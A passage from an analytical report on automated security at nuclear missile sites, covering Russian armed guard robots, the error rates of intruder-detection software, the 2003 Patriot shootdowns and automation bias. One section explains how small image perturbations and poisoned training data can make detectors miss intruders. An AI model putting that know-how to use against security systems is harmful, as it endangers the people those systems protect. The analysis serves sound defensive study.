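With guns, "automatic" and "semi-automatic" often describe only the rate of fire. An automatic weapon keeps firing while the trigger is held down, and a semi-automatic one fires a single shot per pull. Army Recognition's report on the Kozelsk gun uses the words this way. The Russian statements also apply them to aiming and tracking, so the words can't refer only to rate of fire.

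A more likely meaning is that the machine helps a human gunner. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the mount then stays pointed at it while a computer corrects for distance. The Volk-2 has the equipment for this and can follow up to ten moving targets. In semi-automatic mode, the operator might do some of the aiming by hand. In either mode, a person could still choose the target and give the order to fire.

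The phrase could also describe a machine that picks out a person, classifies them as hostile and shoots. To show that a robot does this, the ministry would have to say who selects the target and whether the weapon can fire without a command. Most of what it did say suggests that a human controls the weapon. Andreyev spoke of remote control and of training operators, and according to the November 2016 statement, the Kozelsk gun fires "on the command of the gunner-operator". Thomas cites Russian military writers who reported in 2019, in a discussion of Platform-M, that only a human using remote control was trusted to open fire. Thomas concludes that full autonomy was a goal of Russian robotics but not yet a capability.

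A machine described as a "robot" may be remotely controlled. One Russian classification that Thomas quotes counts remotely controlled devices as the first and most common generation of combat robots.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote in 2021 that the Dym-2 can follow an operator's commands or work "fully automatically", and Lenta.ru also mentions an automatic mode. This could refer only to the cameras, the warning and the rising mount, since neither report says that the gun fires by itself. But the gun may well have an automatic firing mode that commanders normally leave off, like the one on South Korea's Super aEgis II. The safest reading is that a person fires the gun in ordinary service and that nobody outside the missile forces knows what else it can do. Russian doctrine doesn't help much to settle the question, since *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021)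 finds that Russian planners have not spelled out how much autonomy they want their machines to have.

Drones make an automatic mode more tempting. A person running at five metres per second needs 80 seconds to cross the 400 metres that the earlier gun could reach. Even if the mount takes 30 seconds to rise, the operator has 50 seconds to look and decide. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour crosses the 150-metre range of the 2026 version in less than six seconds. Rogatkin promoted the weapon as a way to destroy drones, and asked why Russia was not using it to protect its oil refineries. If the missile forces use it against drones too, an operator with 16 guns will often be too slow. The obvious remedy is to let the guns fire unless somebody stops them, but they would still be pointing at ground where people walk.

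### Launchers on patrol

A silo is easier to guard than a mobile launcher because it stays in one place. Engineers can bury cables, clear the undergrowth and learn which animals set off which sensor. The guards of a Yars launcher, an eight-axle truck with a missile over 22 metres long, have none of these advantages. Kornev explains in *Ядерная редакция* that launchers spread out so that an enemy has to search hundreds or thousands of square kilometres for them. When Russia put its mobile missiles on patrol in six regions in early 2015, it used about 700 launchers and other pieces of equipment, according to TASS's *Topol, Yars ballistic missile launchers on combat patrol in 6 Russian regions* (2015).

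At each halt, the guards have to set up a new protection system in unfamiliar forest. There is no wall to delay intruders, so the guards must detect them much farther away to have the same time to respond as at a walled site. They must also check the road ahead, where saboteurs could lay mines or wait in ambush. Civilians use the same roads and woods, and any of them could set off a nuisance alarm. Concealment makes all of this harder, because radar and radio signals, including those used to control a robot, can reveal the launcher that the guards are trying to hide.

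The Taifun-M is the main vehicle Russia uses to guard its missile bases. The War Zone describes it as having a night sight, a ground radar, links to sensors that the crew place on the ground, and a remotely operated 7.62 mm machine gun on the roof. Its most useful equipment may be the Eleron-3SV, a small drone that the crew launch by hand or from a rail. According to StrategyPage, the drone weighs 4.3 kilograms, can fly for up to two hours and sends video from up to 15 kilometres away. The manufacturer claims a range of more than 15 miles (24 kilometres). One English version of Andreyev's remarks calls it a "combat" drone, but these descriptions mention a camera and no weapon.

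The ministry claims only that the Taifun-M can spot an enemy five kilometres away. That gives ample warning of a saboteur on foot, who needs about an hour to cover the distance, but only three minutes' warning of a hostile drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour. To keep one Eleron in the air continuously, the crew would have to launch at least twelve flights a day, since each lasts two hours at most.

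In February 2016 the ministry said that about 50 drones were helping to guard the missile forces' sites. It did not give their types or weights, or say how they were controlled. In December 2025 it said that Eleron drones had watched the routes and stopping places of Yars launchers during a patrol exercise in Siberia, as Army Recognition's *Russia Drills Deployment of Mobile RS-24 Yars Nuclear Missiles Across Siberia* reports. The drones only search, and people decide how to respond to what they find. A mistake could delay a column or send guards after a hunter taken for an intruder, but the drones can't shoot anyone.

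Enemy drones are now a central concern in training. Topwar.ru's *«Ярс» учится выживать* describes a Siberian exercise that ended by early April 2026. The imaginary enemy attacked Yars launchers with drones. The launchers dispersed and changed position, troops hid the columns behind smoke, and nearby units passed on air-raid warnings. Helicopters or other aircraft, along with several kinds of drone, searched the routes for saboteurs. The account does not mention robot guns.

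No public evidence shows that Russia added new armed robots to its missile bases because of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. The war must have influenced this training, but the ministry did not link the training to the attack in the account of the exercise, and the 2016 Irkutsk exercise had already included a test of tracking drones.

### Which machines are in service

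Some of the Russian claims are much better supported than others. In the table, "confirmed" means that someone outside the Russian state and its media could check the claim.

| Machine | Announced | Tested | Deployed | Independently confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed mobile robot (probably the Volk-2, possibly also Platform-M) | For five sites in 2014, then by 2020 | Yes, according to the ministry, in 2014–2016 | No good evidence | No |
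| Silo gun at Kozelsk (Dym-2) | For silo bases, in 2016 | Passed ministry trials in 2016 | Yes, according to the commander in 2020 and state media in 2021 | No |
| Taifun-M crewed vehicle | For Yars units, in 2014 | Yes, according to the ministry | Yes, in growing numbers since 2013 | The vehicle, yes; its work at the bases, no |
| Eleron drone with Yars launchers | As part of the Taifun-M | In exercises | Yes, according to the ministry in 2025 | The drone, yes; its work with launchers, no |

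The Taifun-M is the most credible entry because the delivery figures are consistent. The ministry reported 14 deliveries in 2016 and planned 12 more for 2017, according to Army Recognition's *Taifun-M anti-commando vehicle fully operational in Russian Strategic Missile Forces* (2017). StrategyPage counted 70 by February 2021, which would require a similar rate of about 15 a year after 2017. Some of the vehicles also appeared in Moscow's 2017 Victory Day parade. But the programme ran late. In 2014 Andreyev said that every unit already converted to the Yars would have the vehicle that year, and under the 2016 statement, all mobile Yars formations were to have it by the end of 2016. Deliveries were continuing in late 2021, though by then more units had converted.

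Allik and colleagues argue that Russia's armed forces made considerable progress with uncrewed systems in the decade before 2021. They therefore think some Western observers are too dismissive in calling Russian military robots a "Potemkin village", a display with little behind it, although the larger Uran-9 combat robot did perform poorly in Syria. The sceptics seem right about the armed vehicle that was supposed to patrol five missile sites in 2014, but they are probably wrong about the gun at Kozelsk, which appeared in trials, in the commander's statement and on television over about four years. Those reports don't give outsiders enough information to estimate how often the gun would mistake a harmless person for a saboteur.

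## Tests of machines that recognise intruders

Researchers have published error rates for software that recognises people and drones. Most tested it at civilian sites, on test ranges or on stored video rather than at missile bases, so their figures cannot be assumed to apply to the gun at Kozelsk or the robots in Nevada. The figures still give a reasonable idea of what such software does well and how it goes wrong.

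### From picture to alarm

A learned detector works from numbers supplied by a sensor. An ordinary camera measures the light reaching each point of a grid, a thermal camera measures heat radiation, and a radar measures the strength, distance and speed of echoes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) explains that a thermal camera's raw signal has between 4,096 and 65,536 levels, but the camera usually compresses these into 256 before the software receives them. Most thermal cameras adjust this compression for every frame, so a person can look different simply because something hot has come into view. In one recording, a detector lost a drone after a sudden change in contrast, although the drone was still visible.

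The software passes the numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. The last layer gives each patch of the picture a raw score for a label such as "person", and a formula turns that score into a confidence between 0 and 1. A common formula is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the raw score. A raw score of 0 becomes a confidence of 0.5, and a raw score of 3 becomes 0.95.

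A training program uses pictures in which somebody has drawn a box around each person. It gradually adjusts the weights to push the confidence towards 1 inside the boxes and towards 0 elsewhere. The confidence therefore reflects how closely a patch resembles the training examples, and may be a poor guide to the chance that somebody is there.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, check whether a detector's confidence matches its accuracy by grouping detections by confidence and counting how many in each group are correct. If a detector reports 100 people with a confidence of 0.9 and only 70 of those detections are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Among the detectors they tested, this gap was smallest for YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors.

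Finally, the system compares the confidence with a threshold and acts. *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, a 2018 Sandia paper by Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues, proposes three possible actions after a fence sensor reacts. If the software classifies the cause as harmless with high confidence, the system logs the alarm without showing it to anyone. If confidence is low, the operator gets a warning with the software's best guess, and if the software classifies the cause as an intrusion with high confidence, the operator gets an alert. On stored video of a fence line, the software told people from background about 93% of the time. The most serious errors are intruders labelled harmless with high confidence, because the operator never sees those alarms.

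### Eight Marines and a robot

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once let US Marines try to beat a machine-learning detector from Squad X, a programme to give small infantry units robots and better sensors. DARPA (2019) describes Squad X exercises in 2018 and early 2019, and the test probably took place around then.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describes a test of whether a robot's sensor could detect approaching Marines, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details. The sensor stood in the open, according to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023). For six days, the Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, they had to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre, "Eight Marines — not a single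 one got detected." Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The detector missed all eight Marines, which is good evidence that it was bad at spotting people who moved in these ways. A detector with a one-in-three chance of catching each Marine would miss all eight only about 4% of the time. That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the attempts as independent and some of the Marines worked in pairs.

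The test is much weaker evidence about detectors in use now. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that it did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The detector had learned from one group of people over six days, and later systems can learn from far more varied pictures. It also worked without a human guard. A guard within earshot would have caught the pair under the box, because they giggled all the way. The story rests on one official's recollection and includes no false-alarm rate.

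The way the detector failed is still relevant, because the Marines needed only a day and no technical knowledge to find movements missing from the training data. A site owner can add somersaults to the training data afterwards, but cannot list everything an intruder might try.

### Fewer nuisance alarms at the fence

Sandia has worked for more than a decade on a different problem, the large number of nuisance alarms. With the company Management Sciences, it developed Deliberate Motion Analytics, software that combines data from radar, video and other sensors. The sensors run at high sensitivity and produce huge numbers of detections. The software joins these into tracks and raises an alarm only when a track looks like somebody heading for the site. Blowing grass, for example, causes many detections, but they rarely form such a track.

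Sandia's software determines from the circumstances whether one sensor is enough, whereas in a simple pair both sensors must always react. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) gives the example of a camera facing the sun, which will miss an intruder that a radar will detect.

*Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) reports the longest and most impressive published record. In 2015, radar and video at a perimeter with two fences produced over 150,000 nuisance alarms in six months, while the system that combined them produced one. The combined system also exceeded the Department of Energy's requirements for detecting walkers, runners and crawlers.

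A later trial covered rough ground outside a fence, where there is more vegetation and wildlife. Russell (2021), in *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video*, reported about 13,000 nuisance alarms a day from the radar, 123,000 from the video software and none from the combined system. But the record covered only 28 hours, and Russell called it premature to state a rate. A system that averaged 2.5 nuisance alarms a day would have about a 5% chance of producing none in that time.

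In another test, described in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2023), the combined system raised 20 nuisance alarms in 23.9 days, all caused by wildlife. That is 0.8 a day, just inside the limit of one per zone per day in US guidance for nuclear power plants. The same paper reports that a radar by itself on a larger test site produced about 167,000 nuisance alarms a day. That rate, nearly two a second, is too high for any operator to assess.

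Sandia has tried the same approach on drones, combining each of three commercial radars with a receiver for drones' radio signals. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports the results of 95 flights.

| Radar | Nuisance alarms a day, alone | Nuisance alarms a day, combined | Drones detected, alone | Drones detected, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 60 | 2 | 23% | 42% |
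| Middle | 509 | 4 | 54% | 67% |
| Best | 33 | 2 | 80% | 88% |

The software reduced both kinds of error for every radar, but the best combination still missed about one drone in eight.

The evidence that Sandia's method reduces nuisance alarms is strong, though it comes from the laboratory that helped develop it. The tests mostly used people who walked, ran or crawled along set paths. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US power reactors, asked for a test by people trying to get past the system, and Sandia planned one for 2026. The project's funding comes from civilian reactor programmes. In 2021 Russell said that the Air Force planned to start building the software into its own security system that year, but this plan is not evidence that missile bases have used it.

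### Unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar fences

The most common weakness of learned detectors is that conditions at the site differ from those in the images or signals they were trained on. Fibre-optic fence sensors are a clear example. They detect vibration, and climbing wire mesh produces different vibrations from climbing barbed wire.

*DUPLE* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained software on recordings from one fence and tested it on another. The software had to distinguish climbing, blows, rain and background noise. Four common neural-network designs were right between 22% and 42% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper's own method reached 63% using five labelled examples of each event from the new fence. Operators might struggle to collect many more at a real site, since somebody has to stage every climb. One of the two fences had only 43 recorded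 climbs.

Cameras have a similar problem with weather. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average precision, a standard score that rises as a detector misses fewer objects and makes fewer false detections, fell by up to 62.9% at night. Better training can narrow the loss. *GIFT* (2026) describes a method that scored 76% in sunny daytime scenes and 63% on clear nights, when its score for people alone was 73%.

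A thermal camera helps in the dark, but its picture can deteriorate. *TriNetra* (2026) combines thermal and visible cameras and gives the thermal picture less weight when its quality is poor. Deliberately degraded thermal pictures still improved the system's score, from 25.0% when it ignored them to 29.2% when it gave them full weight and 43.6% when it reduced their weight.

Small drones are harder to recognise than people. Lenhard and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested seven YOLO detectors on thermal pictures. The detector that missed the fewest drones missed 42% of them, and 37% of its detections were false. Only 3% of another's detections were false, but it missed 54% of drones. At a real site, where drones are much rarer than in the test pictures, a larger share of detections would be false.

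The misses clustered against buildings and vegetation, so a drone missed in one picture was likely to be missed in the next. A real system gets many pictures of the same drone, but this clustering makes the extra pictures less useful. If misses were independent, the detector that missed 54% would miss the same drone in ten successive pictures only 0.2% of the time.

Using a newer or larger model made less difference than changing the training data. Across the seven detectors, average precision ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. When Lenhard and colleagues kept one design and changed its training pictures, the range was 0.13 to 0.75. Changing the camera affected the score even when both cameras filmed the same flights. When tested on the second camera, a detector trained on that camera's pictures scored 0.69, and one trained on the first camera's pictures scored 0.46.

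All these camera studies used compact detectors that can run quickly on modest equipment. Much larger general-purpose models might work better in unfamiliar scenes, but they are slower and the studies did not test them.

### Deception and corrupted training data

An intruder can deliberately look for inputs that a detector handles badly. Changes to an image that are too small for a guard to notice can still mislead the detector, because their effects add up through its layers of arithmetic. Suppose a detector gives a picture of a person a raw score of 3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95. If an attacker changes 100,000 pixels so that each change lowers the raw score by 0.00006, the score falls by 6 to −3, and the confidence drops to 0.05.

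Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that deceptive inputs can make a neural network give the wrong label with high confidence, and that training it on examples of such inputs only partly solves the problem. Deceiving a guard system is harder than editing an image file because the deception has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. If the site also has a radar, the deception has to work on that too.

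Somebody who can tamper with the training data could do damage much earlier, by adding false pictures or labels so that the detector learns the wrong thing. Horowitz and colleagues call this "data poisoning". Testing may not reveal the fault if the test pictures come from the same corrupted collection. Galiardi and colleagues suggest that operators' reviews of uncertain alarms could help to retrain the software. This is sensible because it adapts the software to the site, but the site then has to protect those reviews as carefully as the software.

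Honest mistakes can have similar effects. Lenhard and colleagues found that published training collections included boxes marking drones where there were none, and left some real drones unmarked. Some cameras had also printed text, such as the time, on the picture, and one detector reported drones where there was only text.

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. Detectors have improved considerably since then, but one that misses 42% of drones, or whose score falls by more than half after dark, still needs a person or another kind of sensor to back it up.

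### Ten guards and ten robots

If an intruder must pass ten guards who each have a 10% chance of missing the intruder, and the guards' errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Suppose ten guards, whose errors are independent, are replaced with ten robots that run the same model, and that each robot also misses 10% of intruders. The model has a blind spot that makes every robot miss the same 1% of intruders. Each robot also misses about 9.1% of the rest, independently of the other robots, which brings its overall miss rate to 10%. The chance that all ten robots miss an intruder is almost exactly 1%, or 100 million times higher than for the guards. Testing a single robot would not reveal this difference, because its miss rate is the same as a single guard's.

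The 1% figure also holds only if intruders arrive at random. An intruder who has found the blind spot will use it every time and get past all ten robots.

A shared fault can also make many robots raise a false alarm at once. If ten guards each wrongly report an intruder on one night in 100, and their errors are independent, they will almost never all do so on the same night. Ten robots with the same error rate and a shared fault could all do so on one night in 100, and an officer might mistake their reports for those of ten separate witnesses. For the wider risk of misjudgement, these simultaneous false alarms matter more than a missed intruder.

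The comparison overstates the guards' reliability, because real guards are not independent: they share training, orders, fog and tiredness. It also slightly understates the robots' reliability, because they stand in different places and see an intruder from different angles. But the common-cause failure is real, and buying a different model may not remove it. Lenhard and colleagues found much the same pattern of failures in all seven of their detectors, which came from two generations of YOLO but were trained on the same pictures. Mixing radar with cameras, or keeping some human guards, is likely to help more.

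### How many trials are enough

To find out how often a detector misses intruders, a site owner has to test it with staff posing as intruders rather than wait for real ones. A strong claim about its reliability requires a surprisingly large number of successful trials.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the tester needs roughly 3/p trials without a miss, which is enough to bring that chance down to 5%.

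| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed without a single miss |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

With one miss, the 1% claim requires 473 trials instead of 299. At ten minutes each, the trials in the bottom row would take about 5,000 hours.

According to Steven Horowitz's *Topical Report for DMA* (2026), US guidance for nuclear power plants calls for a 90% chance of detection with 95% confidence, and 30 detections in 30 trials are enough to show this. In its trial on rough ground, Sandia ran 35 trials each for walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling flat. The system detected all 140 attempts. Russell gives the result as 92% for each type of movement, the most that 35 successes in 35 trials can support at the same confidence level. Pooling all 140 would support about 98%, but only for an intruder who moves in one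 of those four ways. Testing another type of movement to the same standard would take another 35 trials, and testing in snow or darkness would take more.

False alarms are easier to count because harmless events happen all the time. Even so, an armed machine would need a very long record. In the base-rate example given earlier, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 3.7 million if at least half its shots were to be at intruders. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 11 million harmless events without an error. A site with 1,000 events a day would need 30 years to collect that many. A force with 150 similar sites could do so in under 11 weeks, but the record would cover only one season.

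Changes to the software also make earlier trials less relevant. Russell planned to repeat the basic detection tests after any change to Sandia's algorithm, to check that the change had not made it worse. An owner who retrained a detector every month would need 299 new trials without a miss each month to keep claiming a miss rate below 1%.

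## Errors of early armed systems: Patriot in 2003 and Uran-9 in 2018

The best evidence of how people behave when a machine reports that they are under attack comes from combat, because trials at a fence don't show this. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. When Russia tried the Uran-9, an armed robot vehicle, in Syria, its operators kept losing control of it. Neither system was guarding nuclear weapons, so their failures are relevant to guard robots only where the conditions are similar.

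### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot is a ground-based system of radars, computers and missile launchers that entered service in January 1984. In semi-automatic mode it fires only with an operator's approval (human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop).

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s American system for defending against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have been used at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when accepting a high risk of error made sense. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another.

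The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for a person to direct each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with the results. It then reduced crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also left Patriot officers less skilled at tracking everything else in the air.

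### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them.

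The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched these criteria.

The criteria also included the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio challenge with a code. The battery challenged the Tornado and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's encrypted challenge, Mode 4, was working, but the battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have prevented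 the Tornado from replying in either mode.

The crew also had little outside information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that a human crew was operating the system without headquarters.

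According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry had witness statements from both countries, so its figure is probably more reliable, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

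DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules and the training. Its explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a working IFF would have saved this Tornado but left the next aircraft with a broken one in the same danger.

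### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a chance to check a target again before firing.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley's 2017 account, interference had caused the radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the missile neared where its target should have been, its seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

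Central Command gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a first battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. This agreement made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

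The two accounts disagree about whether anyone deliberately ordered the shot. Hawley's is more convincing on the mechanism because it explains how the system could produce a missile track, which Central Command's summary did not. Hawley had also studied the inquiry documents for the Army. However, Hawley's 2017 account is a personal recollection, published 14 years after the event.

Central Command's account of growing confidence is plausible under either version. If the same interference affected both batteries, they were no more independent than guard robots that share a software fault.

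### The wrong label and the decision to fire

The classification errors came from broad criteria in one case and, according to Hawley, interference in the other. Hawley's 2007 report says that Patriot tests before the war had already shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but this information did not reach operator training.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Mode 4 identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board also criticised a largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, and weak links between air-defence systems. The war involved only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles but some 41,000 coalition flights.

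These figures illustrate the base-rate problem. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a low error rate, one in 20,500. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. A guard system at a nuclear site is much closer to what happened in 2003 than to this hypothetical, because real attacks on such sites are rare.

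Patriot did well at its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that doubted every warning might have let a missile through. The board nevertheless recommended giving operators more control over the system.

Operators made a separate mistake by accepting the system's wrong labels. Hawley's 2007 report attributes this to automation bias, and the general who commissioned the research complained of "absolute trust in automation". This explanation is only partly right for the Tornado. The Patriot crew's training encouraged trust, but missing equipment also left them with almost no other evidence that could have made them doubt the machine. A more sceptical crew with the same display might also have fired.

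The case for automation bias in the F/A-18 shootdown is also disputed. An Army board thought the officer at headquarters had enough information to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought that judgement relied on hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

A guard who sees an intruder on camera usually has more time than a Patriot crew and can send someone to look. But a guard system could repeat the Tornado error if it treats a missing identification signal as evidence of hostility. For example, it would not distinguish a maintenance worker whose radio badge has a flat battery from someone who never had a badge.

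### Experiments on automation bias

After an accident, it is hard to separate the effects of misplaced trust from those of poor information. Experiments can do so by giving people the same evidence and changing only the advice they receive. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports one such experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI system. The experimenters varied whether they described the adviser as lightly or highly tested.

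People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how overconfident they were and how the testing was described. If the same pattern holds among guards, a short course that explains what a robot can do but not how it fails could make automation bias worse.

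However, the researchers could randomly assign only the advice, not people's knowledge of AI. More knowledgeable participants may have differed in other ways, so the study does not prove that teaching people about AI changes their behaviour. The participants were also members of the public doing a survey task, whereas a Patriot crew believed that their lives were at stake.

Around 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software under conditions closer to combat. The software was meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq, and the Army added a new command post to give crews a fuller picture. Hawley's 2007 report describes simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, as still "all-too-frequent", but gives no rate. The crews' training had also fallen short of its goals, so the test results don't show how much the software and the training each contributed.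 They do show that an owner can know about an error and change the system without removing the error.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a remotely operated, 12-tonne tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, told a Russian conference how it had performed in Syria. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) summarises the talk, and the anonymous blog btvtinfo (2019) gives an English version of the findings.

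| Part | What the Russian account reports |
|---|---|
| Control range | 300–500 metres among low buildings; the design range was up to 3 kilometres |
| Control link | 17 losses of up to a minute and two of up to an hour and a half |
| Sensors | Could identify targets no more than 2 kilometres away; the thermal sight failed twice |
| Cannon | Six firing delays and a failure; could fire only when the vehicle was stationary |
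| Missiles | Eight failures in the launch circuits |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs |

The Uran-9 had to stop to fire because neither its weapons nor its sights were stabilised. Its operators had low-resolution monochrome screens, which btvtinfo lists among the faults. On guard duty, an operator without a clear picture cannot correct a mistaken identification.

The losses of control add up to at most about three and a quarter hours. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that total without knowing how many vehicles took part or how long they operated. An hour and a half without contact would still be a serious fault in a guard robot.

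The account is fairly credible because it came from the ministry's own institute and was embarrassing. Anisimov did not think such vehicles could fight effectively in ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years, and proposed using them mainly against fixed, well-defended targets. But the findings describe unreliable equipment and do not report the Uran-9 firing at the wrong person, so the trial is much weaker evidence about misjudgement than the 2003 Patriot errors.

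In September 2018 C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded* reported work on the vehicle's range, response time and bandwidth. According to Allik and colleagues, the upgrade also increased its thermobaric rockets from six to 12, which would not improve the control link. In January 2019 the head of Kalashnikov, the manufacturer, said the army had adopted the vehicle, Task & Purpose reported. Yet Cranny-Evans (2021) reported that large-scale tests and acceptance into service were planned for 2022. Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, finds no verified combat use in Ukraine. That article comes from a partisan Ukrainian outlet, but it is consistent with the slow progress described in the other reports. None of these sources shows that the developers fixed the faults found in Syria.

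Allik and colleagues explain that buildings weaken radio signals and describe three ways around this: a cable, which can tangle; a relay drone, which needs safe airspace; and greater autonomy, which would let the vehicle keep working without its operator. Thick forest could also weaken signals to any robot that escorts Russia's mobile missile launchers.

### South Korea's sentry guns

South Korea developed two sentry guns that can find and track people automatically. The SGR-A1, built by Samsung Techwin for the border with North Korea, combines cameras with a machine gun. *A Robotic Sentry for Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) quoted a company engineer who said that it had an automatic mode in which it could decide to fire. In 2010, when South Korea was testing the guns at the border, a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that they could not fire automatically.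 Both statements could be true if the company removed the mode or the army disabled it.

The Super aEgis II is a larger gun from another South Korean company, DoDAAM. The BBC reported in *Killer robots: The soldiers that never sleep* (2015) that the gun could find and lock on to a person more than two kilometres away in the dark. The original version could fire automatically, but customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password before the gun can shoot.

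There is no well-documented case of either gun firing at a person without approval. This is only modestly reassuring, because the main accounts of how the guns work come from the companies that sell them, and armies rarely publish the settings they use.

DoDAAM's password and the standby order for Patriot launchers both require a person to act before the system can fire. According to Hawley, this safeguard failed with Patriot because the officer who released the launchers did not realise they would fire at once. A guard who enters a password needs to know whether it permits a single shot or lets the gun select its own targets.

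### Whether new systems are the most dangerous

There is a good argument that armed automation is most dangerous when it is new, because its owner has to write the rules, train the crews and decide how far to trust it before rare faults have had time to appear. Showing with 95% confidence that Patriot wrongly shot down fewer than one aircraft in every 20,500 flights would have taken about 61,500 flights without an error, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

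But the Patriot shootdowns happened 19 years after the system entered service. The Army was more cautious at the beginning, when its guidance ruled out automatic mode, than after the apparent success of 1991. Even if Patriot is considered a new system from the time it took on ballistic missiles, it had 12 years to mature. In that time, tests revealed the classification problem, and in 1992 Hawley warned in an unpublished paper about the risks of relying on automation. People in the Army knew about the fault before the shootdowns, although it was rare in combat.

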